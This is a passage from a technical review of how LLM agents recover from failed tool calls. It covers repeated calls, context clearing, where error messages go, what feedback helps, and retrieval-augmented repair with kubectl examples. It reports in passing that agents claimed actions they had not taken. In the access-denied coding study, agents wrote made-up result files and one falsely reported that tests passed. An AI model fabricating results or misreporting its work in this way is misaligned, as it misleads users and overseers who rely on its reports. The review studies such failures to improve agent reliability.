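The description and the ban together cut exact repeats from 31% to 7%, but the agent solved 8 tasks instead of 10. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent solved 14 tasks with it. Gumaan does not explain this gain, and it may not carry over to other agents because the study tested only one model on 24 tasks.

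One task shows that an agent can stop repeating a failed call without correcting it. The agent had to convert 88 km to miles and save the answer. It passed `content=str(54.6806)` to `write_file`, but the tool's parser rejected the call because it accepts plain values and not nested functions. With the standard record, the agent sent this call five times. Under the ban, it kept the faulty argument and added pieces of the error message as a new argument called `error`. When the harness replaced the failed call with a description, the agent also sent the call five times, so it had evidently worked out the same wrong call again from the task.

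Besides repeating calls, the model wrote prose where the harness required a tool call in 18% of its actions. For instance, it said it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool that cancels it.

### Repetition in larger models

Gumaan found that the inversion was weaker in the larger models of each family because they copied less, but they made no better use of the error message. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion parameters. That estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, so Gumaan advises against using it as a prediction.

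Woo and colleagues later measured corrective gain on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found it positive on average. It was +0.45 nats per token for the smaller models, with up to 35 billion parameters, and +0.52 for the larger ones. The failure record made a repeat more likely in about 12% of items. Comparing this study with Gumaan's does not isolate the effect of model size, because the two used different kinds of failed call. Gumaan's calls were all wrong, whereas some of Woo and colleagues' were correct but failed because of a temporary fault. After a temporary fault, a positive gain is unhelpful because it makes the model less likely to repeat a call that would now work.

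Exact repeats also seem to be rare in larger models. In Kraishan's fault experiments, whose six models included Claude Haiku 4.5, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but used identical arguments each time in only 0.8% to 1.8%. Exact repeats were rare partly because each fault occurred only once, so an agent that repeated a call after a timeout would succeed and have no reason to send it again. Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before acting, with ordinary models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often but recovered no more often.

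Past errors can also lead to new, different ones. A model makes more errors when it sees more of its own errors in its history, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". On a long task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns. This suits tasks where each step depends only on the latest state, but an agent often needs information from much earlier. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning appeared regardless of size in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models used their thinking mode.

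### Should the harness clear the context?

If old failures cause new ones, the obvious remedy is to delete them and start again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues for this with the Context-Contaminated Restart Model, which concerns repeated attempts at a whole task. An attempt consists of T tool calls, all of which must succeed. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, its record stays in the context and raises the failure probability to ε₁ for each call in later attempts. The chances that an attempt succeeds are therefore

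p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T for the first attempt

p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T for each later attempt

An agent with K attempts can succeed on the first. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p₀, it needs at least one success in the remaining K − 1. This gives

P(success within K attempts) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applies the formula to Verdent, a commercial coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives success rates of 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113, the formula gives

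0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) = 0.812

If all three attempts had the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.239³ = 0.986, which is 17.4 percentage points above the actual rate. Assuming eight calls per attempt, Yang calculates that a failed attempt raises the error rate per call from 3.4% to 23.9%, about sevenfold.

The close fit is not evidence for the model, because Yang set the formula equal to the reported 81.2% and solved for p₁, which guaranteed a match. The model also assumes that failed attempts stay in the context, but Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts" without reporting whether the failed ones stayed there.

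Differences in difficulty could produce the same figures without any contamination. Issues that an agent has failed once are harder than average, so its later attempts should succeed less often even if it starts afresh each time. Suppose an agent always solves 73% of issues and has an 11.3% chance of solving each of the rest on any attempt. Even with nothing carried over between attempts, it would solve 76% on the first attempt and 81% within three, which almost exactly matches Verdent's results.

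Yang's own comparison shows how strong this effect can be. The coding agent USEagent, making independent fresh attempts, solved 33.2% of issues on the first and 49.5% within five. If every attempt had a 33.2% chance of solving any issue, five attempts would solve 86.7%. OpenHands, another coding agent, solved 26.8% on the first attempt and 44.1% within five, compared with a predicted 79.0%. These gaps of 37.2 and 34.9 points are about twice Verdent's, though Verdent's was measured over three attempts. Yang attributes the gaps to differences in difficulty between issues and treats those differences as a separate problem, but they could equally explain Verdent's gap.

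Yang advises agents to clear the context before every retry, and calls this "always beneficial". This is true by assumption in the restart model, where failed attempts raise the error rate and clearing them restores the original rate. Yang also offers a formula for the best number of calls per attempt, but because of a sign error in the derivation, the formula minimizes the approximate chance of success instead of maximizing it.

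In Gumaan's experiment, however, deleting each failed step from the context raised exact repeats from 31% to 80% of failed calls. Deleting the step restores the conversation that led to the failed call, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the same call again. For the model's own mistakes, keeping the standard record was better than keeping none, even though the corrective gain was negative for artificial mistakes.

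The two recommendations apply in different circumstances. A fresh start can help if random sampling leads the agent to try something else, or if the failed attempt has filled the context with false conclusions. Under deterministic decoding, the harness has to change the conversation. Gumaan recommends doing this without including the failed call, for instance by adding a short description of the failure.

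### Where the harness puts the error

Woo and colleagues tested whether the placement of the error message affects what a model does next. They compared five forms of the conversation on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Form | Failed call and its result | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool's result |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the user's earlier message, or in a new user turn if the last remaining message is not the user's |
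| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user turn after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user turn |

The note repeats the tool's name, the arguments and the error. The guidance is one sentence chosen for the kind of error (transient, fixable or unrecoverable), such as "the same call should work on a second try". Ambiguous errors get neither the note nor the guidance. Because the guidance states the right action, the experiments test whether a model follows good advice, not whether it can diagnose the error.

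Many of these models gave up too early instead of repeating the failed call. After a transient error, Qwen3 8B never repeated the call under C0, did so in only 8% of cases under C1, and always did under C2. For fixable errors, guidance alone was enough, and the model corrected 2% of calls under C0 and all of them under both C1 and C2. Guidance also helped Qwen2.5 7B stop after unrecoverable errors. When the harness moved the error into a note without guidance, the model stopped in only 30% of these cases, down from 100%.

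C2, which removes the failed call, did best overall in the first round of tests but failed badly on Llama models. After an unrecoverable error, Llama 3.1 8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases, even when the researchers added "Do not call any tool again." When they kept the failed call and its result and placed a new user message after them, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. In the second round, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with no intervention (C0), 2% under C2 and 100% under C3.

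Across all models, C3 led to the right action 3.9 percentage points more often than C2 in the smaller group and 5.3 points more often in the larger group. Nearly all of this gain came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without them, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse with C3, so the best form depends on the model.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into recorded sessions of the coding agent Qwen Code, using one model from each group. C3 led to the right action in 56% and 58% of cases, up from 21% and 23% under C0. Its advantage over C2 was not statistically significant for the smaller model, and for the larger one it was significant only when the researchers counted responses that mixed the right call with others.

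These results seem to conflict with Gumaan's advice to leave the failed call out of the record, since C3 keeps the call and repeats its contents in the note. But Gumaan studied the extent to which smaller models copy wrong calls, while Woo and colleagues scored the choice between repeating, correcting and stopping. For the Llama models, the failed exchange was useful evidence that they should stop.

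### Results on ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet

Choosing the right next action matters only if it helps the agent with the rest of its task. Woo and colleagues added C3 and their rules for sorting errors by wording to the software that runs the model, then tested C3 on two benchmarks.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce the first, ToolMaze, in *When Tools Fail*. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. A fault is either temporary or permanent, and it produces either an explicit error or wrong data that looks valid. After a temporary fault, the agent should try again. After a permanent one, it should use another tool if one can do the job, and otherwise stop.

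Even strong models completed far fewer tasks when their tools had faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks without a fault, 49.0% after a temporary error, 27.0% after a permanent one and about 6% with wrong data. A prompt that warned of tool failures and described how to recover raised its score to 75.5% for temporary errors, 39.5% for permanent ones and 25–28% for wrong data. GPT-5.5 scored 70.0% without a fault and averaged 31.2% across the four faults, or 43.6% with the same prompt.

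Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the extent of these problems in current frontier agents is unknown.

On ToolMaze's explicit errors, C3 raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. Woo and colleagues used only the simplest level of tasks, which offers no alternative tools. The smaller models' pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3% after temporary errors, but only from 48.3% to 51.0% after permanent ones. An agent can't finish the task after a permanent error, so it passes if it stops calling tools.

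Better information about the error would have helped more. A version given the exact type of each error beat C3 by 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones, even though its guidance was placed in the tool's result, which had been the weaker position in the earlier experiments. The researchers' rules had skipped most of these errors.

C3 made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, the benchmark from Kraishan's study. The benchmark has 24 multi-step tasks, each with one timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter or silently altered result. Its score compares the final state of files, accounts and other data with a reference. On explicit errors, C3 changed the score by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, both within the range of chance.

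Kraishan's own results suggest this is because C3 had little damage to repair after a timeout or a renamed parameter. Two runs of the same task without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and neither of those faults clearly lowered that figure. A missing tool lowered it to 39.9%, but Woo and colleagues' rules class that error as ambiguous and give no guidance for it.

### A coding agent without access

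Woo and colleagues also ran Qwen Code on six small programming tasks with Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In one condition, the service refused every request with HTTP 403 because the agent had no access token. The agent could not recover from this error, so any result file it wrote would contain made-up data.

| Service refuses access | Runs that reported the problem | Requests per run | Runs that wrote a result file |
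|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, standard record | 67% | 7.7 | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B, standard record | 50% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Both models, C3 | 100% | 1 | 0% |

The researchers identified reports by keywords and then read every final message. With the standard record, the keyword search had counted seven runs as reporting the problem. In one of these, the agent claimed that the tests had passed after it added an authorization header, and in two others it reported the error but left a made-up result file behind. With C3, the agent described the access error in all 12 runs and never claimed success.

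When the service failed only on the first two requests, Qwen3 32B passed the tests in all six runs with C3 and in three without it, while Qwen3 8B passed in two with C3 and three without. With six tasks per model, these differences are too small to show whether C3 helps a coding agent recover from temporary errors.

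## What information a repair needs

If repairs fail because the model lacks a fact, supplying that fact should make them succeed. Several experiments test this by varying the information the model receives after a failure while keeping the model and task the same. The information comes from a checking program, the tool's author or the experimenter, not from document retrieval. The results can therefore show that knowledge was missing, but not that a search would have found it.

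A list of valid commands more than doubled one model's wins in a text game, but explanations of database errors made almost no difference, and advice made one agent less successful. The effect depended mostly on whether the model already had the information, whether the information pointed to something the agent could do next, and whether anything had detected the failure.

### Valid alternatives in a text game

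Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, used TextWorld to generate 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that takes two steps to reach. The model writes a plan of up to four commands, and the harness runs it from the start of the game. If the plan fails, the model receives feedback and writes another. It gets four calls per game, including the first.

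One plan was `go east`, `open chest`, `take spork`. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The model always saw its rejected plan again, and the feedback took one of four forms:

- **Raw error:** "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." The count starts at 0, so command 1 is `open chest`.
- **Location:** labelled fields with the position and text of the failed command.
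- **Alternatives in prose:** the position, the text and up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point.
- **Alternatives in fields:** the same information in labelled fields.

The list of alternatives included `take spork from type 4 chest`. When the list was in labelled fields, the model kept `go east`, replaced the other two commands with `examine type 4 chest` and `take spork from type 4 chest`, and won.

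| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, games won | Won after feedback | Llama 3.1 8B, games won | Won after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Location | 18 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Alternatives in prose | 35 | 26 | 29 | 23 |
| Alternatives in fields | 36 | 27 | 29 | 22 |

The alternatives account for nearly all of the improvement. Location seems to have helped Qwen a little, but three of its four extra successes came from first plans, before it had received any feedback. First plans varied slightly because the prompt named the condition. The location fields also added almost no information, since the raw error gave the position and the model could see its own plan. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether location would help a model that didn't already have it.

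More attempts did not make up for the missing information. Ray and Goyal varied the limit on calls in 15 of the games. With raw errors, Qwen won 4 games and Llama won 2, whether the limit was four, six or eight calls. With the alternatives in fields, raising the limit from four calls to eight increased Qwen's wins from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

The list helped more with producing plans that ran than with winning games. With raw errors, 35 of Qwen's 50 games ended on an invalid command. With the alternatives in prose, only 2 did, but Qwen still lost 15 games, a gap like the one between pass rate and correctness.

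TextWorld's feedback is also unusually informative. In the spork game, the list contained the winning command, so the model only had to pick it out. Few tools can list every action that would work at a given moment, and a manual can give only part of that list. The kubectl manual, for example, cannot list a cluster's namespaces.

The gains contrast with results from Gumaan's much smaller models, in which richer error messages had almost no effect on repetition. The gains agree better with evidence from programming. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 65 complete bug reports. Without the suggested fix, the odds that a coding agent resolved the bug fell by about a third. Removing the bug's location had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because an agent can often find the right file by searching the code.

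Errors from running code show a similar pattern. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the message includes the undefined name. Assertion error messages often show little more than that the output was wrong, and models repaired about 45% of these errors on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Assertion errors may also be harder to fix regardless of the message. Models repaired about 63% of them on MBPP, which has shorter problems.

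### Explanations of database errors

Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, studied a case where the model already had most of the facts it needed. Cypher is a language for querying graph databases, which store records and the links between them. Their system, LAST-CQ, used each of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to turn 2,471 questions into Cypher queries. The models worked from the database's schema, which lists its kinds of record, link and property.

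When a query failed, LAST-CQ checked it against the schema and, if it found a mismatch, had a model write a hint. One query for average ratings by year used `YEAR()`, an SQL function that Cypher lacks. The hint named the Cypher equivalent, and the model changed the expression to `date(r.date).year`.

To measure what these hints added, the researchers repeated the corrections with the database's raw error message in place of the hint. Across the six models, LAST-CQ had tried to correct 1,917 queries. The new query's results exactly matched the reference answer in 20.9% of cases with hints and 19.9% with raw errors. Hints did slightly better on four models, made no difference on GPT-4o mini, and did worse on DeepSeek-Chat (17.9% against 20.2%).

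The change that Prokopiou and colleagues call "removing schema grounding" affected only the hint. In both conditions, the model that rewrote the query had the schema in its prompt, along with its own earlier attempts. The result therefore shows that an explanation added little for models that could already look up the right names, but not how they would have done without the schema. The study never had the model retry without any error text, so the value of the raw error is unknown.

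Even the one-point advantage of hints may come from the scoring. The correct answer to 230 of the 1,917 queries was an empty result, and the benchmark's text-overlap score gives full marks to any non-empty result for these. Without these queries, raw errors scored slightly higher than hints, 0.365 against 0.350 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They cite an independent study as support, but its results are less favourable to raw errors. Tomczak (2026), in *CYGNET*, gave five Google models 98 broken Cypher queries and up to three attempts at each. The models produced a valid query in 75.1% of cases with the raw error, 87.6% with a plain-prose description of it, and 89.0% with the most elaborate format. Every prompt included schema information.

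Tomczak attributes the differences mainly to malformed replies with no usable query, rather than to worse repairs. Gemma 4 31B did much worse than the other models with raw errors. Without it, the gap between raw errors and prose descriptions narrows from 12.5 points to 7.9. The prose description could also include a suggested replacement, such as `Sample` for the misspelt `Smaple`, so its advantage may not come from the wording alone.

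Neither study shows whether a Cypher manual would have helped. Among the errors that Prokopiou and colleagues could classify, LAST-CQ recovered from 88% of schema violations, which the schema in the prompt could resolve, but from none of the 31 syntax errors. The schema could not resolve syntax errors, so a lack of documentation about Cypher could explain these failures. But four of Tomczak's five models repaired at least 79% of syntax errors with the most elaborate format. Those were simple errors that a program had inserted, such as a missing keyword, so the syntax errors LAST-CQ faced may have been harder.

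### Hints compared with extra attempts

An agent that gets a hint usually also gets another chance to act, and either could explain an improvement. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Beyond Function Calling*. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. A service may time out, an output field may be renamed, an argument may be lost before it reaches the tool, or two sources may disagree. Every task can still be solved, for example by retrying or using a second source. The best of twelve models solved 51.3% of the tasks.

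The researchers then ran five models on 200 of the tasks under three further conditions.

| Condition | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| After a failed attempt, ten more rounds without a hint | +3.5 to +11.5 |
| After a failed attempt, a hint about what is wrong with the tools | +25.5 to +35.5 |
| Reliable tools from the start | About +35 to +50 |

GPT-5.4 Mini solved 84.0% of the tasks with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 77.5% and 53.5%. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail because they can't diagnose the problem, and can often recover once they know what it is. In the full benchmark, every model's most common response to a first error was to call the same tool again, but the models that retried most often were not consistently the most successful.

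Some of the advantage of hints over extra rounds may have come from permission to keep trying, because the prompt allowed agents without hints only one retry per failed tool. The hints were also better than anything a harness would normally have, because the language model that introduced each fault wrote the hint for it. Outside a benchmark, a person or program would have to find the explanation for each fault.

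### Steps the agent can carry out

A true explanation of a failure can still leave the agent worse off. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. They replayed tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and let the agent continue from the same point with different error messages. The agents could use the tools in the task but had no terminal, browser or clock.

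Xu and Wu wrote 24 scenarios for each of seven kinds of failure and ran every message three times per model. Four of the seven kinds show the range of results. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the agent recovered, averaged over the models.

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a step naming the right tool | Cause and a step the agent cannot take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
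| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

When the mistake was in the agent's own call, the error message hardly affected recovery. The agent could reread the call and see, for example, that it had sent "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number. For this kind of error, and for missing arguments, wrong tools and nonexistent IDs, no message changed recovery by more than four points compared with "Operation failed."

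Agents can't tell from the call that a login has expired, so stating the cause helped. Naming the login tool as well added little, because the agents could find it in their list of tools. When the message recommended a terminal command instead, many agents stopped, even though the login tool was still available. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, and GPT-5.5's from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu suggest that the newest models follow written instructions more literally.

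For rate limits, which cap how often a client may call a service, agents did worse when they knew the cause. When the error message was only "Operation failed.", they often repeated the call, which worked because the simulated limit lifted at once. When told they had hit a rate limit, they usually stopped. Telling them just to wait before retrying left recovery at 6%, while naming the call to repeat raised it to 88%. Outside the experiment, stopping is less clearly a mistake because the limit may still be in force. The same applies to missing permissions, since a new login restored them in the experiment but a real refusal may be final.

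Real error messages often recommend steps that an agent can't take. Xu and Wu examined 150 widely used MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of 67 messages about credentials that recommended a next step, 62 called for a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. A developer can have a small model delete such steps before the agent reads them. Doing so restored recovery from expired logins to 82%, but for a rate limit or a missing permission, it would also delete the useful steps. Retrieved documents could also recommend steps that an agent can't take, since they are usually written for people with a terminal too.

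### Advice compared with a neutral reminder

Advice may seem to work only because it gives the agent another turn. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) controlled for this with a neutral reminder. The agents worked in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, where they had to read files, check existing issues (entries for bugs and tasks), create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and report, so the tasks tested whether the agent carried out the steps rather than its ability to write.

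Gupta injected faults such as rate limits, server errors and a false confirmation that the work was complete. The agent received either advice or a reminder, but only if it tried to finish with steps outstanding. The advice listed those steps and gave rules for handling them. The reminder offered the agent one more turn to keep or revise its answer. Because of when it appeared, even the reminder was a sign that the work might be incomplete.

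| Model | Change in success with advice instead of the reminder (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.06 |

The last two results are inconclusive because some runs have no known outcome. For GPT-4o mini, advice turned 20 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes. All 20 of these new failures followed rate limits of one or five seconds. After receiving the advice, the agent called no more tools and reported the task incomplete. The advice had ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have led the agent to treat a short delay as final, but Gupta could not confirm that this sentence was the cause. In Woo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the guidance stated the right response to each kind of error.

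A revised version combined advice with information about which operations had run. With it, GPT-4o mini completed 82 of 96 tasks, compared with 72 with the reminder. On new tasks of the same type, it completed 161 of 192, up from 142. Some of the gains came in cases where GitLab had created an issue but the confirmation never reached the agent. In such cases, the agent cannot tell from the response whether to create the issue again. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) argues more generally that stronger reasoning cannot guarantee the right action when two states look the same to the agent but require different actions.

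An agent can sometimes find the missing information itself. In these experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without the revised advice, so the advice could not improve their completion rate. They could check whether the new issue existed by listing the project's issues, so the extra information probably saved them a step at most.

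Both models, however, failed all 12 of their runs in another set of tasks, where GitLab rejected the first three attempts to change anything and only a fourth could succeed. They stopped after two or three rejections, whether they received suggested actions or a neutral message. Both ran at a low reasoning setting. Nothing in the errors indicated that a fourth attempt would work, so giving up after three server errors may be sensible.

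Advice could also harm a strong model. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gupta found that the original kind of advice lowered success by 7.9 points compared with the reminder. The advice produced 17 losses, all during bursts of server errors, and no gains.

### Failures that nothing detects

All this feedback depends on a check that detects the failure. In Ray and Goyal's experiment with 15 HumanEval problems, the harness ran one visible test on each program that Qwen wrote and kept the remaining tests for the final score. Every program passed the visible test at the first attempt, so Qwen never received any feedback, even though one program later failed a hidden test.

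ToolBench-X avoided this problem by checking agents' answers against the correct ones and giving a hint or extra rounds only if an answer was wrong. The early self-correction studies that Huang and colleagues criticized also used correct answers in this way. Agents in real use have no correct answers to check against, and in Kraishan's experiments, agents often accepted plausible wrong values.

A harness can detect some silent errors with a rule, as LAST-CQ does by treating an empty result as a failure. One of its queries searched for organizations whose name contained "new energy technologies" and found nothing because the match was case-sensitive. Without diagnosing the query, the system sent the model a fixed list of suggestions, including a search that ignores case, and the new query found results.

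The rule is wrong when the correct answer is empty. Among the 230 such queries in the comparison, 54 of the corrections with raw errors wrongly returned records. More generally, the model repairs a query until it passes the check. LAST-CQ obtained a non-empty result for 94% of the queries it tried to correct, but only about a fifth of the corrected queries exactly matched the reference. A language model judged 83% of the recovered results at least partly correct, though its figure was nine points too high in a sample that a person also labelled.

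Better detection can matter more than better explanations. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a commercial checker found rule violations in code, located each one and stated what a repair should achieve. With these findings, three coding agents repaired 69% to 93% of the planted defects, a gain of 43 to 48 percentage points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of detection from the effects of giving the location and the goal. But nine free checking tools on default settings together found only 8 of the 31 defects, so an agent that relied on them would have received no feedback about the other 23.

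## How retrieval-augmented repair works

In the experiments described so far, a researcher or a checking program supplied the missing fact. Retrieval-augmented repair has to find that fact in a collection of documents, using only the information the agent has when a call fails. RAG-Repair, which Tsay and colleagues published in October 2025, does this in two phases.

The build phase happens once, before the agent starts work:

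1. The developer collects documents about the tool. For kubectl, Tsay and colleagues used 101 pages of the official manual and 186 StackExchange questions that had been voted up and mentioned a valid kubectl command.
2. The software splits the documents into chunks of 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words.
3. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
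4. A database called Chroma stores the vectors with their text.

The run phase follows each failed call:

1. The harness passes on the user's request, the failed call and the error text.
2. The software uses these three items as the search key and turns the key into a vector with the same embedding model.
3. The database returns the chunks whose vectors are nearest to it.
4. A model receives the request, call, error and chunks, and writes a new call.
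5. The harness runs the new call. If that fails too, the process can start again with the new call and its error.

Tsay and colleagues assume that each call serves a request in ordinary language and that the tool's response describes the error in words. IBM Research released the method as part of the Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, an open-source Python library.

### Embeddings and distance

An embedding model gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so it can match a question about "recent warnings" to a page about "events" even if the two share no words. RAG-Repair uses all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers (Spark NLP, *all-mpnet-base-v2 from sentence-transformers OpenVINO*, 2025).

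To compare the key q with a chunk p, the database subtracts their numbers position by position, squares the differences and adds them up:

squared distance = (q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + … + (q₇₆₈ − p₇₆₈)²

A smaller distance means a closer match. For example, suppose the key has the vector (0.6, 0.8), with two numbers instead of 768.

| Chunk | Vector | Squared distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
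| Listing events in a namespace | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |
| Restarting a deployment | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40 |
| Listing the server's API versions | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80 |

The database would return the chunk about events first. Euclidean distance is the square root of these figures, but taking the root would not change their order.

Many systems instead use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the vectors. When every vector has length 1, as in the example, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so both measures give the same ranking. This may be why Tsay and colleagues found almost no change in pass rate when they switched to cosine similarity.

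The chunk size is close to the embedding model's limit. By default, the model drops anything after the first 384 word pieces (short words or parts of words). At about four characters per piece, a 1,500-character chunk of English comes to 375 pieces, but flags and resource names tend to split into more pieces. The end of some chunks may therefore have no effect on the search, although the repair model still receives the text. A long error trace could also push part of the key past the limit.

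The database can also miss the nearest chunk, because it saves time by following links between neighbouring vectors instead of checking every one. In an example from Chroma, a search of 50,000 vectors missed one identical to the query. With more thorough settings, the search found it but took 7.5 milliseconds instead of 5.3. A collection of 287 documents is far smaller, so a poor match between the key and the right page is probably the greater risk.

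### Keyword ranking with BM25

The toolkit can rank chunks with BM25 instead, according to the Agent Lifecycle Toolkit's *RAG Repair* documentation. BM25 is a formula that scores a chunk by the words it shares with the search key. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. For a chunk of average length, each word in the key contributes

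ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f(k + 1) / (f + k)

Here N is the number of chunks in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, and f is the number of times the word occurs in this chunk. The constant k, often set to about 1.5, controls how quickly the score levels off as the word repeats. The full formula also lowers the score of long chunks, which are more likely to contain the word by chance.

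Suppose a collection has 1,000 chunks, of which 600 contain `pods` and 5 contain the flag `--field-selector`. BM25 gives a chunk 5.20 for containing the flag once, but only 0.85 for containing `pods` three times. If the failed call used the flag incorrectly, BM25 would therefore rank the few chunks that explain it near the top.

Error messages suit this kind of search because they often contain exact strings, such as flags, error codes and field names. Someone who asked about the same error on StackExchange probably pasted the same message. Gradient Flow's *Addressing Context Loss in RAG Systems with Contextual Retrieval* warns that embeddings may miss exact matches for unique identifiers and technical terms, while BM25 can miss passages that express the same idea in other words.

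BM25 gave a lower pass rate than embeddings on all four models that Tsay and colleagues tested it with. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the wrong term in a failed call is often missing from the right page.

A system can also combine embeddings with BM25. In a 2024 post, Anthropic reported that using both, with added context for each chunk, reduced failed retrievals by 49%, or by 67% when another model also reordered the results. Docker offers a similar combination for its agents. The toolkit's documented setting selects one or the other.

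### Repairing `kubectl get alerts`

The toolkit's documentation gives the alerts example in full. The user asked the agent to "Get all alerts in the otel-demo namespace", where `otel-demo` holds a demonstration application. GPT-4o turned this into `kubectl get alerts -n otel-demo`, which failed because the cluster "doesn't have a resource type" called `alerts`.

This error shows that one name is invalid but doesn't suggest another. Resource types are the kinds of object a cluster stores, such as pods and services, and a model that didn't learn their names in training has to guess. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B wrote `kubectl api-versions`, which prints the API versions the server supports. The similarly named `kubectl api-resources` would at least have listed the resource types.

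With retrieval, the repair model also receives the passages the search found. Tsay and colleagues print the prompt in their appendix. It opens with a statement that the model has failed to answer a question, wording that seems to come from a question-answering agent. It has separate places for the manual and other documents, followed by the user's request, the failed command and the error.

The model must give a kubectl command first and then explain its reasoning in bullet points. Su and colleagues' prompt asks for the diagnosis before the corrected call. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation after the command can't help it choose the command, although a reasoning model may work out the problem before it answers.

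The prompt also includes a warning that the user may have made a typo and a suggestion to list all namespaces. Listing them can help if the namespace is misspelt, but it won't answer the original question, so the agent would need another step. The final instruction requires a kubectl command as the answer, so this prompt, like Su and colleagues', is poorly suited to unrecoverable errors.

Llama wrote the command `kubectl get events` after it was given the manual page for it. Events are short records of what has happened in the cluster, such as a pod failing to start. The page named a real resource close to what the user had asked for, and Tsay and colleagues counted the repair as correct. The full command also needs `-n otel-demo`, or kubectl will list events in its default namespace. A user whose monitoring system sends its own alerts might have wanted those alerts instead, and Llama could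 not have determined this from the manual.

GPT-4o did not need the page to correct the command, so it evidently already had the information about events. It did not use that information until its own call had failed.

### The toolkit component

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes ten components, each aimed at a different kind of agent failure. Some check a tool call before it runs, while RAG Repair handles calls that have already failed.

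To set up RAG Repair, a developer points it to a folder of PDF, HTML or JSON files. Manual pages can go in a subfolder called `man` and everything else in one called `doc`, matching the two places in the prompt. After a failure, the harness gives the component these inputs:

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| `tool_call` | The failed call |
| `error` | The tool's response, which should describe the error (optional) |
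| `nl_query` | The user's request or a description of the task (optional) |
| `messages` | The conversation, from which the component infers the task if `nl_query` is missing (optional) |
| `original_function` | The tool itself, if the component should run the new call (optional) |

The component returns the new call and the text of the passages it used. If the developer supplied `original_function`, the component also runs the new call and returns the result. This saves a step, but the agent can't inspect the call before it runs. Without `original_function`, the harness can check the new call or ask a person to approve it.

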